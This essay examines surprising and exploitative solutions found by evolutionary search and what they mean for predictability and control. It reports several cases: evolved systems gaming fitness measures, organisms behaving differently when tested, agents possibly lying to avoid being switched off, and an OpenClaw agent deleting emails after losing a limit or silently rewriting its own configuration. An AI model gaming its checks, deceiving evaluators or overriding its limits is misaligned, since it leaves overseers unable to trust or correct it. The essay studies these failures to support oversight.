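One test of a surprising solution is whether the people who set the goal would still want it after learning how it works. The owners of the course site would presumably keep their ugly box, so it is a valid discovery. The basil recipe and the pandemic strategies would also be valid if they worked, but the evidence doesn't show that they do.

In NERO, a video game from Miikkulainen's research group, players train a team of robots that evolve during the game. Players can put up walls so that the robots learn to go around them. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls instead. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the commercial software that ran the game's physics. Once the developers fixed it, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

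The five-in-a-row player is harder to classify as a valid solution or an exploit. In 1997, Miikkulainen's graduate class held a tournament of a game like tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose outputs could specify squares extremely far away. It evolved to open with such a move, which won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. The move was legal, and the entry won the tournament. Miikkulainen told Beyer that it was "a very creative way of winning." But the move is nearly worthless in five-in-a-row itself, and an opponent that stored only the occupied squares would not crash. The solution was valid if the goal was to win that tournament, but it was an exploit if the goal was to play the game well, since the wins provide no evidence of skill.

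In work published in 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move the hand of a simulated robot arm to a target in midair. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found they had accidentally disabled the main motor, which turns the whole robot around its vertical axis. The evolved controller slowly turned the arm away from the target at the elbow and then whipped it back, so that its momentum carried the robot around. It repeated this until the hand reached the target.

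Miikkulainen has presented the arm as a success. In his 2016 VentureBeat article, he used it to illustrate solutions that are "truly unexpected but still effective", and he told Beyer that a robot on Mars with a lost wheel should be equally inventive. The collection he co-wrote with Lehman and colleagues includes the same story among the accidental discoveries of bugs, next to NERO and the five-in-a-row player. Both descriptions are fair. The arm reached its target without cheating, and a controller that can work around a dead motor is valuable. Cully and colleagues later developed this idea deliberately, with a six-legged robot that practices many gaits in simulation and, within two minutes of being damaged, finds one that still works.

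However, the researchers wanted a controller for a working arm, and the swinging motion was useless for that. It also hid the fault, since the final result met the goal and only the long running time and strange movement revealed the problem. Whether the trick would work on a physical arm depends on details such as friction in the dead joint, since too much would keep the robot from turning. How to classify the movement depends on whether the damage was part of the problem or a mistake in setting it up.

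In another simulation, which Miikkulainen credits to Kenneth Stanley, two robots collected food for energy and then collided, and the stronger one won. At first, the evolved robots simply went to the nearest food. Later they planned routes and responded to their rivals. The most sophisticated robot moved toward some distant pieces of food, which drew its rival into a long and tiring trip, and then took the last piece nearby. This behavior is hard to interpret, but by Miikkulainen's account the robot broke no rule and used no bug, so it looks like a valid discovery.

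On the podcast, he described it as "something like a theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know, want or intend. But the behavior doesn't require that ability. A network may have evolved to turn a certain way when a rival is at a certain distance because robots that did so won more often, without representing the rival's intentions. Researchers could check by pairing the robot with a rival that ignores the bait. If the robot kept making the same false move after repeated failures, a fixed response would be the better explanation. Miikkulainen made a similar point minutes later about self-driving cars, saying that they can predict what pedestrians will do without anything that deserves to be called a theory of mind.

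### Is the search free of human bias?

Miikkulainen concludes from the basil story that human biases can get in the way of good solutions and that "evolution does not have such biases." This is correct in the sense that Ascend scores a page by its conversions, so nobody's taste can eliminate an ugly page that a designer might never have tested. But the same is true of any search that relies on a score alone, including the grid used to pick the basil recipes.

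People also shaped all three applications before the searches began. For the course site, they wrote every phrase and supplied every color the program could use, and they kept the banner's color fixed. Each of the first candidates differed from the human design by one change. Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues complain that designers often make the list of options as short as possible, which leaves little for evolution to discover. In the pandemic project, people chose the restrictions and used their strictness to represent economic harm.

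The basil team chose its three variables because earlier research had shown that they affect aroma. In the second round, it kept new recipes close to previous ones to "implement the bias", in the paper's words, that good recipes resemble those designed by experts. In Miikkulainen's version, the search could not go past 18 hours until a person decided to lift the limit. The search showed that the limit mattered, but a person had to judge that removing it was safe and sensible.

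Evolution lacks some human preferences, but it has biases of its own. Lehman and colleagues describe two-wheeled robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive toward a light. The textbook solution steers with small corrections, but many robots evolved to reach the light by spinning in loops. Far more combinations of settings produce spinning than delicate steering, so evolution was much more likely to find it. Spinning also turned out to be more robust, but a search could favor an inferior solution in the same way simply because it is easier to encode.

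### How often it happens

When asked on the podcast for surprising results from his own work, Miikkulainen said "it happens all the time." Published cases can't confirm this, because people publish the ones worth telling. Lehman and colleagues invited anecdotes through mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a collection they call "greatest hits." Nobody counted the runs that produced ordinary results or none. This selection affects exploits as much as valid discoveries, because exploits such as a robot climbing walls also make good stories.

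Of the systems described, Ascend could come closest to showing how often evolved solutions surprise their designers. Miikkulainen writes that it has been used on hundreds of web interfaces and routinely improves conversion by 10 to 200 percent, but he doesn't say how many of the winning designs surprised anyone. To find out, a company would have to ask its designers before each search what they expected to win and publish the results of every project.

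## What unanticipated solutions mean for predictability and control

Miikkulainen values evolutionary search because it can find solutions its designers missed, but the same freedom lets it find ones they would have forbidden. A rule against every strange candidate would have kept simulated robots from walking up walls, but also ruled out growing basil under constant light. Designers can't exclude only the bad surprises unless they can foresee them.

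### Why the code does not reveal the result

Programmers often can't tell what their own program will produce. Lehman and colleagues point to a well-known result in theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. The code of an evolutionary search specifies how to vary and score candidates, but not which candidate will win. When the candidates are web page designs, the winner depends on random mutations and on what thousands of visitors do. Even if a simulation would repeat itself exactly on a second run, predicting its result usually takes about as much computing as running the search.

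This makes results harder to predict, but people can still examine them afterwards. A company can review a garish web page before publishing it and take it down if customers complain. An evolved neural network that steers a robot is harder to check, because its behavior depends on what the robot encounters and no test covers every situation. If the network also keeps learning in the field, the version in use soon differs from the one the engineers approved.

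Loss of control is a separate and more serious problem than unpredictability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control." Control depends on what a system can do before someone notices and stops it. An unpredictable web page is far from a loss of control. An expert may be able to predict every step of a simple computer worm as it copies itself from machine to machine, yet the worm may still be very hard to recall.

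### Miikkulainen on limits, lying and cheating

Miikkulainen wanted a damaged Mars robot to improvise, but in the same 2015 interview he told Beyer that robots "have to be safe" and have to work under conditions nobody can fully anticipate. He didn't explain how to achieve both. The two aims conflict on Mars because a radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, so an operator on Earth can't stop a bad move in time. One compromise is to prepare a repertoire of behaviors in advance, as Cully and colleagues did with the gaits of their six-legged robot. Engineers could examine the whole repertoire before launch, but the robot couldn't use any solution outside it.

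On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, Miikkulainen said he hoped for human-level AI and described AI as a tool that people build to help them, like cars or language. He said an AI that didn't care about people might be possible in the far future, but not in the foreseeable future, while people are the ones building it, so builders are "always in a position of limiting what it can or cannot do." This is a good argument that builders can set limits, but it doesn't show that the limits will work as intended, and his own stories about software bugs are a reason to doubt it.

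He was less confident that people could believe what agents tell them. Fridman asked whether agents could evolve a way to explain their world to humans. Miikkulainen thought it possible if the search rewarded communication that helped both sides reach a common goal. But he also thought it quite likely that agents would learn to lie, perhaps to please people or to avoid being switched off. A useful message can still be false, so he said people would need to understand the agents' internal representations much better to check it. This weakens his point about limits, because a builder who relies on an agent's own reports can't be sure that the agent stays within those limits.

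Miikkulainen also expected some learning agents to reach their goals by cheating, although he thought the most successful would be honest. He favored tolerating a few cheaters because diversity helps a population find better solutions. He based this partly on simulations, described in 2025 slides by him and colleagues, of hyenas stealing a kill from lions. The program places ten hyenas around a lion. If at least four enter a circle around it at the same time, they get the kill. If fewer enter, they die. Up to six can therefore stay out of the circle without making the raid fail, and some evolved to arrive late. Others charged in and usually died, or turned back at the edge, which was mostly a disadvantage too. Yet these behaviors led to hyenas that waited at the circle until enough of them had gathered.

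A reckless simulated hyena can waste only computing time, but a single dishonest agent with access to a hospital's records could do great harm even if all the others were honest. It would make sense to tolerate cheaters during a search and exclude them from use, but Miikkulainen didn't make that distinction. He did say, when discussing systems in which complexity emerges from simple rules, that the challenge is to control and guide that complexity so that it becomes useful.

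Miikkulainen's October 2025 slides include none on safety or control, and in his post on the textbook that November, he presented solutions that "even their designers might not anticipate" as an attraction. The textbook's chapter *Neuroevolution of Behavior* states that humans are ultimately responsible for deploying evolved strategies and therefore need to be confident in them. The book has four authors, but in a post for Cognizant Miikkulainen listed behavior and decision-making among his contributions, so the chapter is good evidence of his view. The chapter's approach works better for advice that a person can decline than for agents that act on their own.

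### How the safeguards can fail

Miikkulainen's methods contain several safeguards, although he often presents them as ways to make evolution practical. The first is that people decide what the search may change. In a project described in *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a program searched for land-use changes that would reduce carbon emissions. The team did not let it clear primary vegetation or alter urban areas. A high score cannot override these limits, but they only prevent harms that people anticipated.

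The same project shows that such limits can fail to account for how concentrated the changes are. The program measured the burden of a strategy by the percentage of land it changed, and the best strategies made the largest possible changes in the few places where these did the most good. By that measure, converting all the farmland in one district counts the same as converting a hundredth of it in each of a hundred similar districts, although the farmers in the one district would be affected far more.

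Another safeguard is to start the search from solutions that experts have proposed, which the textbook suggests may make the results easier and safer to deploy. Starting from them makes the first candidates familiar, but it doesn't determine where the search ends. In the chapter's small example, evolution improves on three expert solutions by adding an action that none of them included.

For dangerous or expensive problems, a surrogate model protects people from the early trials. But the search may exploit the model's errors, especially when it looks for unusual solutions. Suppose a million candidates are equally good, and the model's typical error is 1 point for the 990,000 familiar ones and 3 points for the 10,000 unusual ones. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the most overrated familiar candidate will look about 5 points better than it is, and the most overrated unusual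 one nearly 12. The search will almost certainly choose an unusual candidate, even though it is no better than the others.

Updating the model during the search can reduce this problem. In one test, the correct strategy was a sine curve, and the team repeatedly retrained the model on new data while strategies evolved against it. After 75 rounds, the best evolved strategy matched the curve, although the current model still rated an irregular curve higher. The strategies that lasted had done well under many versions of the model, each with different errors. Updating the model doesn't help when every version has the same error, which can happen if the data contain nothing like the new situation.

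In March 2021, the pandemic project's models predicted an explosion of cases in India that people found hard to believe. The models had learned from surges of the delta variant elsewhere, and they were right. They did much worse with the omicron variant, which spread too fast for them to learn from one country before it reached the next. An official could not have done well in both cases by always overruling surprising forecasts or by always following the models.

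Real trials of the best candidates provide a further check, but small trials miss rare harms. If a strategy causes no accidents in 300 independent trials, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, or around 1,000 accidents in 100,000 uses.

Finally, a person chooses among the trade-offs the search has found. The textbook recommends giving that person confidence estimates, readable rules and a way to try out alternatives. In the pandemic project, Miikkulainen's system informed a decision on opening schools in Iceland in fall 2021. But a chart of cases against strictness can't show a harm that neither axis measures. The person also needs time to investigate, and may stop investigating if new recommendations arrive every day and most look reasonable.

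### What researchers learned from exploits

The 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues offers practical lessons about finding exploits, which come from about fifty authors and not from Miikkulainen alone.

The stories collected by Lehman and colleagues are a strong reason to distrust the fitness function, the measure that experimenters use to score solutions. They write that experimenters often overestimate how well this measure captures what they want. For example, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tested GenProg, which repairs faulty code through evolution, on a broken sorting program. They checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

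Closing one loophole may leave another open. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their center of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that had been lowest rose from the ground. This produced long poles with heavy heads, which fell over and swung their feet into the air. Before the search begins, it helps to ask how a candidate could get a top score without doing the task. Preventing exploits is still hard, because the search can use any loophole the designer misses.

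Scores that look too good are a reason to examine the behavior that produced them. Krcah discovered the second trick by watching the creatures after some of their scores had improved nearly tenfold. Robert Feldt became suspicious when evolution almost immediately produced near-perfect controllers for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The controllers applied so much force that the number representing it became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing.

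Testing can fail too. In one experiment, digital organisms evolved to behave differently when the system was testing them. This is a reason to supervise systems in real use and keep the ability to stop them. The researchers in these stories could fix the software and start again, but a hospital or an airline may not be able to.

AI safety researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, define it as a search finding undesirable ways to maximize a human-designed fitness function. Their example is a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and learns to puncture its bag so it can collect the same dirt forever. They cite the 2018 collection, which Clune and Lehman helped organize.

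### Can designers steer open-ended systems?

Reward hacking can happen even when designers try to score exactly what they want. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search is harder to control because its designers reward something else, such as survival or novelty, and hope that useful solutions will emerge. They distinguish the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that drive the search, and the incentives that the resulting agents develop. Evolution selected for reproduction, for example, but humans developed desires that they can now satisfy while using birth control. They think a gap between the explicit incentives and the agents' own can be good, since people also pursue justice and art. The same gap could give an artificial agent aims that its designers never wanted.

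Ecoffet and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether people can steer such processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations but propose useful experiments. Researchers could run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers to see how far the results diverge. They could also set up a novelty search to find as many new behaviors as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because the search normally identifies behaviors that cause crashes by trying them.

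In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that unpredictability is part of what makes a system open-ended. They define an open-ended system as one that is both novel and learnable to an observer. Let L(t, T) be the expected error when an observer who has seen the system's outputs up to time t predicts its output at a later time T. The system is novel if, for every T, there is a later time T* with a larger error, so that L(t, T*) > L(t, T). It is learnable if watching for longer reduces the error, so that L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

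The novelty condition shows why a single safety test before release isn't enough. But that condition describes an observer who has stopped watching, and under the learnability condition, an observer who keeps watching makes better predictions. The definition therefore supports repeated testing as much as it supports pessimism. It also doesn't cover harm. A program could write ever more surprising melodies without becoming dangerous, and Sheth and colleagues measure harm separately.

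Among other measures, Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviors known to be safe and limiting how much each output may differ from the last. Both measures would restrict the large jumps that Miikkulainen recommends using a population to make. Sheth and colleagues accept these limits for high-stakes uses and would allow more freedom in art and games. They also claim that no system can improve speed, novelty and safety together. Their example is OpenClaw, a software agent. Its users had added more than 5,400 skills within 60 days of its launch, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the skill registry. This shows that one project grew faster than its security did, but it doesn't rule out that better testing tools could improve all three.

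Evolution can also help find flaws. Feldt's aircraft experiment led to early work on using evolutionary search to test software. Sheth and colleagues agree that open-ended methods can make other systems more robust, but point out that the methods need safety checks of their own.

### Cheating and broken limits in other AI systems

Systems trained without evolution can also find exploits. Sheth and colleagues note that systems built on language models may learn reward hacking and mislead their evaluators with persuasive but incorrect answers. Companies train these models mainly by gradient descent, which Miikkulainen classifies as hill climbing. An agent may cheat because its training rewarded cheating or because it finds a shortcut while working.

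Limits can also fail when the goal is neither tempting nor impossible. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) demonstrates loss of control in agents whose tasks are legitimate and solvable, and concludes that long tasks require preserving the prohibitions as carefully as the goal. Sheth and colleagues describe a case that involved no creative solution. A user had told an OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the routine that condensed it dropped this instruction. The agent then began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

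Builders can enforce limits from outside, for example by cutting off an agent's internet access, instead of relying on its memory. Those limits also have to cover the agent's own settings. Sheth and colleagues report that an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its configuration file, and that nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks. Some add-on skills for OpenClaw let agents change their configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user.

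Both OpenClaw cases weaken Miikkulainen's argument that builders can always limit what AI does. The people who built and ran these agents could set limits, but one agent lost its limit by accident and the other could rewrite its own instructions.
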